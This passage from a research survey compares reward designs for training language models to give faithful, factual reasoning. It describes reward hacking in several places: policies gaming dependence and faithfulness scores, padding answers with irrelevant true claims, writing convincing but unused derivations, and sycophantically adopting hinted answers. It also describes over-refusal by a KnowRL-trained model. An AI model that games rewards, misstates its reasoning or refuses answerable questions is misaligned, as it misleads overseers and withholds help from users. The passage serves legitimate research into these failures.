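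The sum may have failed partly because of its weights. In the published formula, a correct answer adds 3 points and the listeners can add up to 9, although Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the sum as balanced. A wrong rollout with nine matches scores 9, while a correct one with five scores 8. For SR in the April study, the two maximum rewards are equal. This explanation is untested, because no run gave correctness a larger weight.

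Listener agreement also depends on how hard the question is. On an easy question, all three listeners may reach the right answer whatever the partial rationale contains. The gains in accuracy and hint reporting largely disappeared when one randomly chosen listener was used instead of three different models.

Some of the differences come from only a few questions. One of the four benchmarks has 120 questions, and the hint measure counts only those where the hint changed the answer, so REMUL's 2.6-point gain there amounts to about three questions at most. The 2.8-point gain on a benchmark with 3,259 questions is firmer evidence.

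Training directly on hint reporting raised it by 12.6 points but lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and reduced the early-answering area from 0.43 to 0.39. The policy had learned to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning.

### Rewarding dependence on the rationale

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a policy for depending on its own reasoning. Their task is to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given point in a group conversation or stay silent. The reward is

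R = m(1 + 0.3·dep)

where dep is 1 if the policy's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short. A wrong decision earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 or 1.3. The gate works as intended, but neither the decisions nor the measured dependence on reasoning improved beyond the results of accuracy-only training.

The experimenters traced the failure to the way they measured dependence. Cutting the untrained model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so a changed decision did not necessarily show that the content mattered. Disrupting the usual format pushed the model towards speaking almost every time, as it does without reasoning. A policy could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever the passage contained.

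Another problem is that nearly all of these changes were from silence to speaking, so the bonus must have gone mostly to correct decisions to stay silent.

A better measure is the difference between the two rates, which shows how much the retained half of the reasoning moves decisions back towards the original ones. It was 12.6 points for the untrained model. Three accuracy-only runs gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points, and three runs with the bonus gave 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3. The averages, 2.9 and 8.4, differ by 5.6 points, but the accuracy-only runs span 18 points. Comparing one run of each kind could have made the bonus look helpful, harmful or irrelevant. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons between rewards need repeated training runs, however many test examples each run is evaluated on.

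Weak training may also have contributed. With the original settings, about 15 in 16 groups were saturated. More varied sampling reduced this to about 3 in 16, but decision quality still reached the same ceiling. The experimenters do not report how dependence on reasoning changed in that run.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that cutting or corrupting a rationale confuses two things, namely whether the policy uses its reasoning and whether it notices missing or false information. CRoS instead shuffles the steps and leaves their wording unchanged. A frozen copy of the starting model then estimates how probable the original answer is after the ordered and shuffled versions:

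F = log-probability with original order − average log-probability with shuffled order

Each log-probability is an average over the answer's tokens. If the log-probability is −0.1 with the original order and −0.7 and −0.9 with two shuffled orders, F is 0.7.

CRoS ranks the correct rollouts in each group by F, converts the ranks to evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, multiplies these by a weight λ, and adds the results to the answer reward. With λ = 0.3 and three correct rollouts, the rewards are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7, apart from a small format term. Wrong answers get no rank-based bonus or penalty.

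The experimenters trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five unfamiliar kinds at five difficulty levels. Average accuracy was 41.3% with λ = 0.3, 39.8% with λ = 1.0, and 38.0% with the outcome reward alone. One likely reason for the drop at λ = 1.0 is that the lowest-ranked correct rollout then earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer. Adding the raw score F with a weight of 1.0 gave 34.5%, worse than the outcome reward alone, because the scale of F varies between questions. In a test with five times as many problems, the advantage of λ = 0.3 over the outcome reward shrank from 3.3 points to 1.7.

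The same experiments compared CRoS with earlier measures used as rewards, each given only when the answer was correct. The table shows results at the default difficulty. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning was correct, and the third column of figures is calculated from the first two.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Correct answers | Correct answers with accepted reasoning | Share of correct answers accepted | Hints acknowledged | Average tokens |
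|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.0% | 15.3% | 42.5% | 20.2% | 1,331 |
| None | 44.2% | 18.8% | 42.5% | 18.8% | 1,890 |
| CIR | 34.0% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 316 |
| SR | 40.9% | 15.3% | 37.4% | 13.3% | Not reported |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 41.4% | 17.3% | 41.8% | 16.1% | 754 |
| CRoS | 45.8% | 19.4% | 42.4% | 34.0% | 1,762 |

CIR produced short rationales, and only 30% of them explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. A policy can raise its CIR by leaving out useful information, because an answer that is close to a guess changes easily when the rationale is cut. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes reduced the share of rationales with self-correction from 18% to 12%, since a policy that corrects an inserted error is less affected by it.

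These results conflict with the April study, where CIR and SR improved rationales without reducing accuracy. The two studies used different policies, tasks and reader models, and the April study added its rewards to wrong answers as well as correct ones. Its evaluation also relied largely on the measures used in training, while Yu, Chen and colleagues added outside measures and unfamiliar tasks. Lowering CIR's weight to 0.3 and ranking its scores, as CRoS does, still left accuracy lower than with the outcome reward alone.

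CRoS had the highest rate of correct answers with accepted reasoning, but the third column shows that this came from getting more answers right. Among correct answers, the share with accepted reasoning was no higher than for the untrained model. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, this share was 46.2% under the outcome reward and 50.6% under CRoS, which is some evidence of better reasoning in the larger model.

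The policy trained with CRoS acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed, but it scored worse on sycophancy, the tendency to adopt an answer because someone suggests it (0.218, compared with 0.139 for the outcome reward). If these scores are the rates at which the policies switch to the hinted answer, the CRoS policy follows a hint without acknowledging it on about 14% of questions, compared with 11% for the outcome-reward policy. The CRoS policy was also less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

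### What graders prefer and what trains well

An earlier project tested combined rewards on human readers. In 2023, Ramnath and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on five question-answering datasets with a method called MARIO. It used four rewards:

- Plausibility is VERA's estimate of whether the rationale agrees with common sense.
- Consistency is how much the rationale raises a trained reader's probability of the correct answer. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.3.
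- Diversity is based on the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats.
- Correctness is an ordinary answer check.

MARIO kept the reward for each property separate instead of adding them together. It sorted generated rationales into bands for each property and put a marker for each band in front of the text. After training, the markers for the highest bands prompted the model to write rationales that were good on every property. A version that multiplied the rewards had a lower combined score for all five datasets.

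Annotators compared MARIO's rationales with those of a model fine-tuned on GPT-3's rationales. A majority preferred only MARIO's rationale on 66.6% to 83.2% of questions, depending on the dataset. This comparison does not separate the effects of the rationale rewards and the correctness reward.

On the science dataset OpenBookQA, researchers compared MARIO with a model repeatedly fine-tuned on rationales that had led to correct answers. The two had almost the same accuracy (66.1% and 65.9%), and the automatic scores for their rationales hardly differed. Yet annotators preferred MARIO's rationales on 69.7% of questions and the other model's on 22.9%, so the rewards had improved something that the automatic scores barely measured.

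The rationales that graders prefer are not always the best ones to train on. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, compared two scores for ranking rollouts that had earned the same answer reward. Self-certainty favours text the model wrote with high confidence in each token. UID-Conj favours responses in which entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, varies over the whole response but changes smoothly from one part to the next.

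In the blinded comparison, GPT-6 Luna rated one correct response at a time, alongside its problem, without seeing which method had chosen it. It scored validity, sufficiency, consistency and relevance from 1 to 5. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the responses chosen by self-certainty had a win rate against randomly chosen correct responses that was 13.2 percentage points higher than their loss rate. For UID-Conj, the win rate was 7.7 points lower than the loss rate.

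Training gave a different order. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Preference training paired the highest-ranked correct responses with the lowest-ranked ones, and weighted fine-tuning gave more weight to correct responses with higher scores.

| Method | No ranking signal | Self-certainty | UID-Conj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 25.5% | 27.5% | 27.6% |
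| Preference training | 27.8% | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 27.6% | 28.1% | 29.5% |

Without a ranking signal, preference training used random pairs, and fine-tuning weighted all correct responses equally. The clearest result is UID-Conj's 1.9-point gain in weighted fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.4). The intervals for its gains in preference training and on the reinforcement-learning transfer benchmarks include zero.

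In the reinforcement-learning runs, agreement with the majority answer replaced a reference answer, and the ranking signal could change a reward by at most 0.05. But Gwak and Ritter note that the signal's weight nearly cancels when every rollout agrees, as λ2 does in any saturated group. Some of the gain may therefore come from having any update at all. Random scores produced a smaller improvement, to 26.0%.

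A judge that is good at rating rationales may therefore be poor at predicting which ones will improve accuracy. The study graded the rationales only before training, so it does not show whether the model wrote better or worse ones after training with UID-Conj.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Whether a reward can encourage faithfulness depends partly on where its score comes from.

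| Score | Source of the number | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's plausibility | A model trained on true and false statements | Learned judgement |
| Legibility ratings and blinded model grades | A prompted model reads the text | Learned judgement |
| SR and listener agreement | Whether other models' answers match | Behaviour of a reader model |
| MARIO's consistency | Change in trained readers' answer probabilities | Behaviour of reader models |
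| CRoS | Answer probabilities from a frozen copy of the starting model | Behaviour of an earlier model |
| CIR and the Why2Speak bonus | The policy's answers when its reasoning changes | Behaviour of the policy |
| Self-certainty and UID-Conj | The policy's token probabilities | Behaviour of the policy |
| MARIO's diversity | A count of repeated word sequences | Calculation from the text |

A text-only judge gives a policy no direct incentive to use the reasoning it writes. Suppose one policy solves 16/64 by dividing, while another recalls the answer and then writes the same division as an explanation. The judge receives identical text and must give both the same score. It does reward more convincing text, so if inventing a tidy derivation is easier than solving the problem as described, training will favour the invention.

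Pan and colleagues call this problem "faithfulness bias". They attribute it to the policy optimising a proxy for reasoning quality instead of the quality itself, and they trace biases towards long responses and towards crediting the wrong steps to the same cause.

A judge may penalise honesty. In one example from Yu, Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips and supplies a wrong answer, 0.24609375. The policy trained with CRoS calculates the correct value, 0.234375, then states that the supplied answer differs and adopts it. The policy trained on sensitivity to mistakes writes the incorrect equation 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 = 0.24609375 and does not mention the supplied answer. A judge that rewards confident, orderly text could easily prefer the second rationale.

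*Why2Speak* gives a more general example of rationales improving without better evidence that they are faithful. After training with the bonus, the policy's stated reasons for speaking matched the dataset's labels more often (47.4%, up from 37.8%). But tests of the model's internal activations found no sign that it had represented those reasons before writing them. The labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on only 38.3% of the cases they checked.

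False explanations often contain mistakes. In the coin example, the multiplication is wrong, so a judge that checks arithmetic would reject the explanation. Checking for mistakes helps when the policy has to distort a step to reach its answer, but not when the policy gives a valid explanation that it didn't use to reach the answer.

A valid derivation is also more likely to be the one a policy used when the problem is too hard to solve without working through it. The April comparison between reasoning and direct answers supports this, because policies relied least on their rationales on tasks they could learn without any reasoning.

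Scores that depend only on the text can also encourage faithfulness indirectly. SR, listener agreement and CRoS would all score identical text the same, whichever policy wrote it. Yet REMUL and CRoS made policies more likely to acknowledge hints, and REMUL also made their answers more sensitive to changes in the rationale. None of the experiments above trained a policy on a text-only judge of soundness and then tested whether the policy used its reasoning, so the size of the problem for such judges is unknown.

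Scores based on the policy's behaviour can give identical text different credit, but the results for CIR and the Why2Speak bonus show that a policy can score well without reasoning better. A developer who uses one of these scores as a reward needs a different test to check whether the reasoning has improved, preferably one that separates its content from its format.

How much faithfulness matters also depends on the reader. A student who wants to understand why 16/64 equals 1/4 can learn from a valid division even if the policy memorised the answer. But a developer checking whether the policy followed a planted hint cannot tell from a correct explanation that the policy never used.

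## Effects on factual consistency

An exact-match check discourages false final answers. When the answer is a fact, an answer reward can also improve a model's recall, provided the check isn't too strict. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30% to 46% when a language model graded the answers, but only to 32% when the reward required an exact match. Neither kind of check covers the claims in a model's reasoning before its final answer.

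Suppose four rollouts answer the earlier question of whether Australia's capital lies north of Melbourne. Each names the capital, gives two latitudes and draws a conclusion. A plausibility scorer gives them the scores s below, with B's confident text scoring higher than A's, where the model hesitates between two cities. The score e is the average of three marks, one per sentence: +1 if a reference text supports the sentence and −1 if it contradicts it.

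| Rollout | m | s | Advantage from m + s | e | Advantage from m + e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Canberra, 35° south, so yes | 1 | 0.7 | +0.80 | 1.00 | +1.30 |
| B: Sydney, 34° south, so yes | 1 | 0.9 | +1.11 | 0.33 | +0.56 |
| C: Canberra, 35° south, but concludes no | 0 | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.33 | −0.56 |
| D: Hobart, 43° south, so no | 0 | 0.8 | −0.57 | −0.33 | −1.30 |

When the reward is m + s, training reinforces B most strongly, even though B's premise is false. D names the wrong capital but gets less than half the penalty of C, which has the facts right but reverses the comparison. When the reward is m + e, A ranks first and D last.

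A scorer with no reference text can recognise a false claim only if it learned the relevant fact in training. Even VERA is not meant for encyclopedic facts. In Di and colleagues' experiment, most mistakes in the convincing wrong solutions were false claims.

### Why answer-only rewards may increase false claims

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on three tests of truthfulness. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 8 and 19 points lower than DeepSeek-V3. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to false reasoning steps.

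The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because several of the reasoning models had only learned to imitate R1's text. Also, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests.

Li and Ng argue that a 0-or-1 reward makes updates unstable when correct answers are rare. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average update is proportional to p and its standard deviation to √(p(1 − p)). The standard deviation equals the average at p = 0.5 and is about ten times the average at p = 0.01. In their theorem, Li and Ng describe the variance at small p as extremely high, but it is high only relative to the average update and shrinks in absolute terms as p falls.

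They also argue that the policy must keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, which produces more false claims. They assume a minimum amount of exploration without showing that the reward enforces it. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no reward and, as in any saturated group, no update.

These arguments concern prompts that the policy rarely or never solves. The simpler explanation for false premises in rationales with correct answers is that m gives credit to the whole response.

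The reward also directly encourages guessing if it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. When both earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, so guessing is better than refusing. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a cause of overconfidence.

Rewarding refusals can instead make a model refuse too often. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested a model trained with KnowRL, a method whose answer reward is 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, an attempt earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below 2/3.

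The KnowRL model refused to answer 93.0% of 500 short factual questions, compared with 10.2% for its starting model. The number of right answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excludes refusals.

Gui and colleagues set the rewards from the starting model's results. Refusing an answerable question earns 0, a right answer earns the starting model's error rate, and a wrong answer loses the starting model's success rate. If the starting model was right 30% of the time and wrong 60%, a right answer earns +0.6 and a wrong one −0.3, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the probability of being right exceeds 1/3. If the two rates are reversed, the threshold is 2/3. A more accurate starting model therefore needs a higher probability of being right before answering is better than refusing.

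### Rewarding each step for agreeing with evidence

Li and Ng's remedy is Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which uses an evidence score like e in the example:

reward = m + average factuality label of the sentences

The labels come from HHEM-2.1, a model from Vectara that checks statements against a source. A sentence gets 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise, including filler such as "Wait". The evidence consists of Wikipedia passages supplied with the training questions.

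Neither term in the formula gates the other, and the average label has twice the range of m. A wrong answer after fully supported reasoning therefore earns 1, more than the 0 earned by a right answer after fully contradicted reasoning.

FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage for sentences labeled false in a response with a positive advantage, and for sentences labeled true in a response with a negative one. In rollout B, the false claim about Sydney gets −0.56 and the two true sentences keep +0.56. Oddly, the correct sentence about latitudes in rollout D gets +1.30, more than twice as much as the equally correct one in B, because D's advantage was −1.30 before the reversal. Among responses with negative advantages, FSPO therefore reinforces true sentences more strongly when the response is worse overall.

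Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives scores before and after training. Higher is better on every test.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
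| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are relative to untrained models, so they include the effect of ordinary training on mathematics. In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. All three models started below that, so part of the improvement there may come from learning to give a usable verdict.

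In the ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, FSPO's training curves on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA were higher than those for the answer check alone and those for the same summed reward without the sentence-level reversals.

### Tests on newer reasoning models

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) retested FSPO on small models that already wrote long rationales, using questions that came with a passage containing the answer. They call text faithful if the passage supports it, regardless of whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

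Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave supported answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6.0% of its rationales were supported in every sentence. The latter figure was 39.1% when counting only the sentences that mattered to the answer. Under answer-only GRPO, the share of supported answers rose while the share of fully supported rationales fell.

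The next table averages results over five datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that the passage supports, then the answers' F1 score.

| Policy | Untrained | Answer check | FSPO | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

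FSPO avoided the drop in supported answers that the answer check caused on Qwen3-1.7B, but barely improved either Qwen3 model over its starting point. Its large gains in the original study therefore did not carry over to these models and tests.

Nie and colleagues use the same evidence checker but count its score only when the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. Otherwise, each supported sentence in the rationale gets 1 and each unsupported one gets −1, before penalties for repetition. They added one of these penalties because the policy learned to collect rewards by writing true sentences that contributed nothing new.

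The method also cuts a rationale at its first unsupported sentence and has the policy write a new continuation from there. This resampling lets GRPO directly compare two continuations of the same text. Without it, 67.2% of the R1-distilled model's answers were supported, only one point above the untrained model, although its F1 was still 9.4 points higher. Most of the improvement in support thus depended on the resampling as well as the scoring.

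The improvement extended to the rationales. A different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the sentences in rationales that led to correct answers. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the R1-distilled model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Gui and colleagues apply a stricter test, counting a step as faithful only if it uses the evidence needed to answer the question. A true but irrelevant statement therefore fails. Their method scales down the credit for unsupported steps when a response has a positive advantage, and the blame for faithful steps when the advantage is negative. Unlike FSPO, it never reverses the sign of an advantage, so a true sentence in a bad response cannot get extra reinforcement.

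Compared with earlier methods based on verifiable rewards, it lowered the rate of wrong answers by an average of 4.7 points and raised correctness by 1.6 points on three question-answering datasets. *FARCA* (2026) reports further gains from assigning factual credit more precisely. With two 3-billion-parameter models, its method scored an average of 1.75 and 2.21 points higher than the strongest earlier factuality method on hallucination benchmarks.

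### When there is no single answer to match

A request for a biography has no single correct answer, so m is undefined. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, replaced the answer check with a reward that counts factual claims:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·rel

T is the number of factual claims in the answer and F is the number that web search results support. The first term measures factual precision and the second rewards detail. The relevance term, rel, is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

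VeriScore, an automatic tool, extracts and checks the claims. The original version took about two minutes per response, so Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and reduced the time to under five seconds. The tool scores only the final answer, so it does not penalise false claims in the preceding reasoning.

The results are averages over six benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with different versions of the reward. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's.

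| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

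Without the relevance term, the policy raised its score with true statements that did not answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment described him as an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding only precision and detail gave the highest precision in the table and the worst win rate.

Dropping the detail term did not make answers less detailed than the starting model's. Chen and colleagues warn that plain precision, F/T (correct claims divided by total claims), favours short answers because one correct claim scores as well as fifty. With 1 added to the denominator, one correct claim scores 0.50 and fifty score 0.98, so even the precision term rewards some detail.

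Under the same formula, a small relevance weight can discourage padding in accurate answers but not in poor ones. An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.45. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.81, while losing the relevance comparison subtracts only 0.1. If 18 of 20 claims are supported, the same padding adds only 0.07, less than the possible 0.1 loss.

Amatya and colleagues repeated this method's training for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original length, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. The run shows little benefit from brief training but does not refute the full-length result.

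True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies. The reward rose with the number of these claims, so the model had an incentive to pad its answers. But 36% was at the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers, which suggests that the model had not yet exploited this incentive in such a short run.

Chen and colleagues did not validate their results with human graders, but Amatya and colleagues checked 300 VeriScore labels by hand. Where their two annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. As a reward, it would rarely credit a false claim but would often penalise a true one for which the search found no support.

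### Citing the evidence for each step

Table questions make it possible to combine an answer reward with a much narrower evidence check. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained models to cite the table cells behind each reasoning step. For example, the step "Team A had 15 wins" should cite the cell containing that number. Their reward is

reward = answer F1 + 0.3·citation validity + 0.5·entailment + 0.2·parsimony

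with −1 added if the output is not in the required format. Citation validity is the share of cited cells that exist. For entailment, a separate model reads the contents of the cited cells and estimates the probability that they support the step. A step without citations scores 0, and the reward uses the average over all steps.

The parsimony score penalizes steps that cite too many table cells. A step scores 1 if it cites up to three cells and 0 if it cites eight or more. The score falls linearly in between, so a step that cites five cells scores 0.6.

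The three citation terms add up to at most 1, which is also the reward for a perfect answer. A wrong answer with perfect citations therefore earns 1, while a right answer with no citations earns at least 1.2, because a step that cites nothing still gets the full parsimony score. After training with this reward, the average F1 over six models was 0.09 higher than after fine-tuning on examples alone, and average entailment rose from 0.224 to 0.826. The ablations, run on the two largest models, removed one reward term at a time.

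| Training | Qwen 7B: F1 | Entailment | Parsimony | Llama 8B: F1 | Entailment | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.576 | 0.234 | 0.888 | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.830 |
| Full reward | 0.619 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.647 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Without entailment | 0.635 | 0.117 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.031 | 0.996 |
| Without parsimony | 0.612 | 0.952 | 0.604 | 0.626 | 0.899 | 0.575 |
| Without citation validity | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.993 | 0.617 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

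Without the entailment term, answers were about as accurate as with the full reward, but the cited cells almost never supported the steps. Entailment was lower than before reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that rewards for correct answers and well-formed citations do not produce well-supported reasoning.

Without the parsimony guard, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. The extra cells did not raise the entailment score, so the guard mainly kept the citations easy to check.

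The high entailment scores warrant caution because the same model supplied the training reward and the test score. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy argue that a policy merely exploiting the scorer would not depend so heavily on the entailment reward, but such a policy would also score worse if that reward were removed. Some models ended up writing a single step per answer. Restating one cell is an easy way to get a high entailment score, but it leaves out any comparison or calculation the question requires. The researchers say human evaluation is the necessary next step.

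### When the evidence is misleading

Evidence scores detect errors that a plausibility score can miss, but they need a suitable source, and the choice of source affects the score. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) notes that existing factuality methods largely rely on external knowledge. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, measured precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers.

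A source can also lead to a false answer. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. An answer that Orwell wrote it in 1949 seems to match the document but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948.

One reward model was trained to evaluate each sentence in the same three steps. It first predicts whether the documents support the sentence, then generates reasoning about what this implies, and finally predicts whether the sentence is correct. Human annotators had labelled support and correctness separately, and could consult other sources when labelling correctness. The reward model can therefore reject a claim that the documents support, or accept a true claim that they omit.

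The reward model still had difficulty finding incorrect sentences, which made up only 13% of the dataset. Its F1 on them was 0.338, or 0.345 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.319 for a model trained only on correctness labels for each sentence. This improvement is small, and a policy trained on the score would still encounter many mistaken labels.

Ma and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter policy using either the reward model alone or the reward model combined with a model that picked the preferable of two answers. GPT-4.1 graded the results on 94 difficult search questions and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset.

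| Reward | Search: fully correct answers | Search: correct sentences | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 88.8% | 66 | 90.8% |
| Preference | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Support, then correctness | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

Neither reward alone was consistently better than the other, and combining them gave the highest score in every column. On the search questions, the combination produced six more fully correct answers than the preference reward.

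Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing evidence-based and plausibility rewards, but it has no exact-match term. The two rewards also overlap, because the preference model compared each new answer with a reference answer that the evidence-based model had given a perfect score. Even the preference-only run therefore relied partly on evidence.
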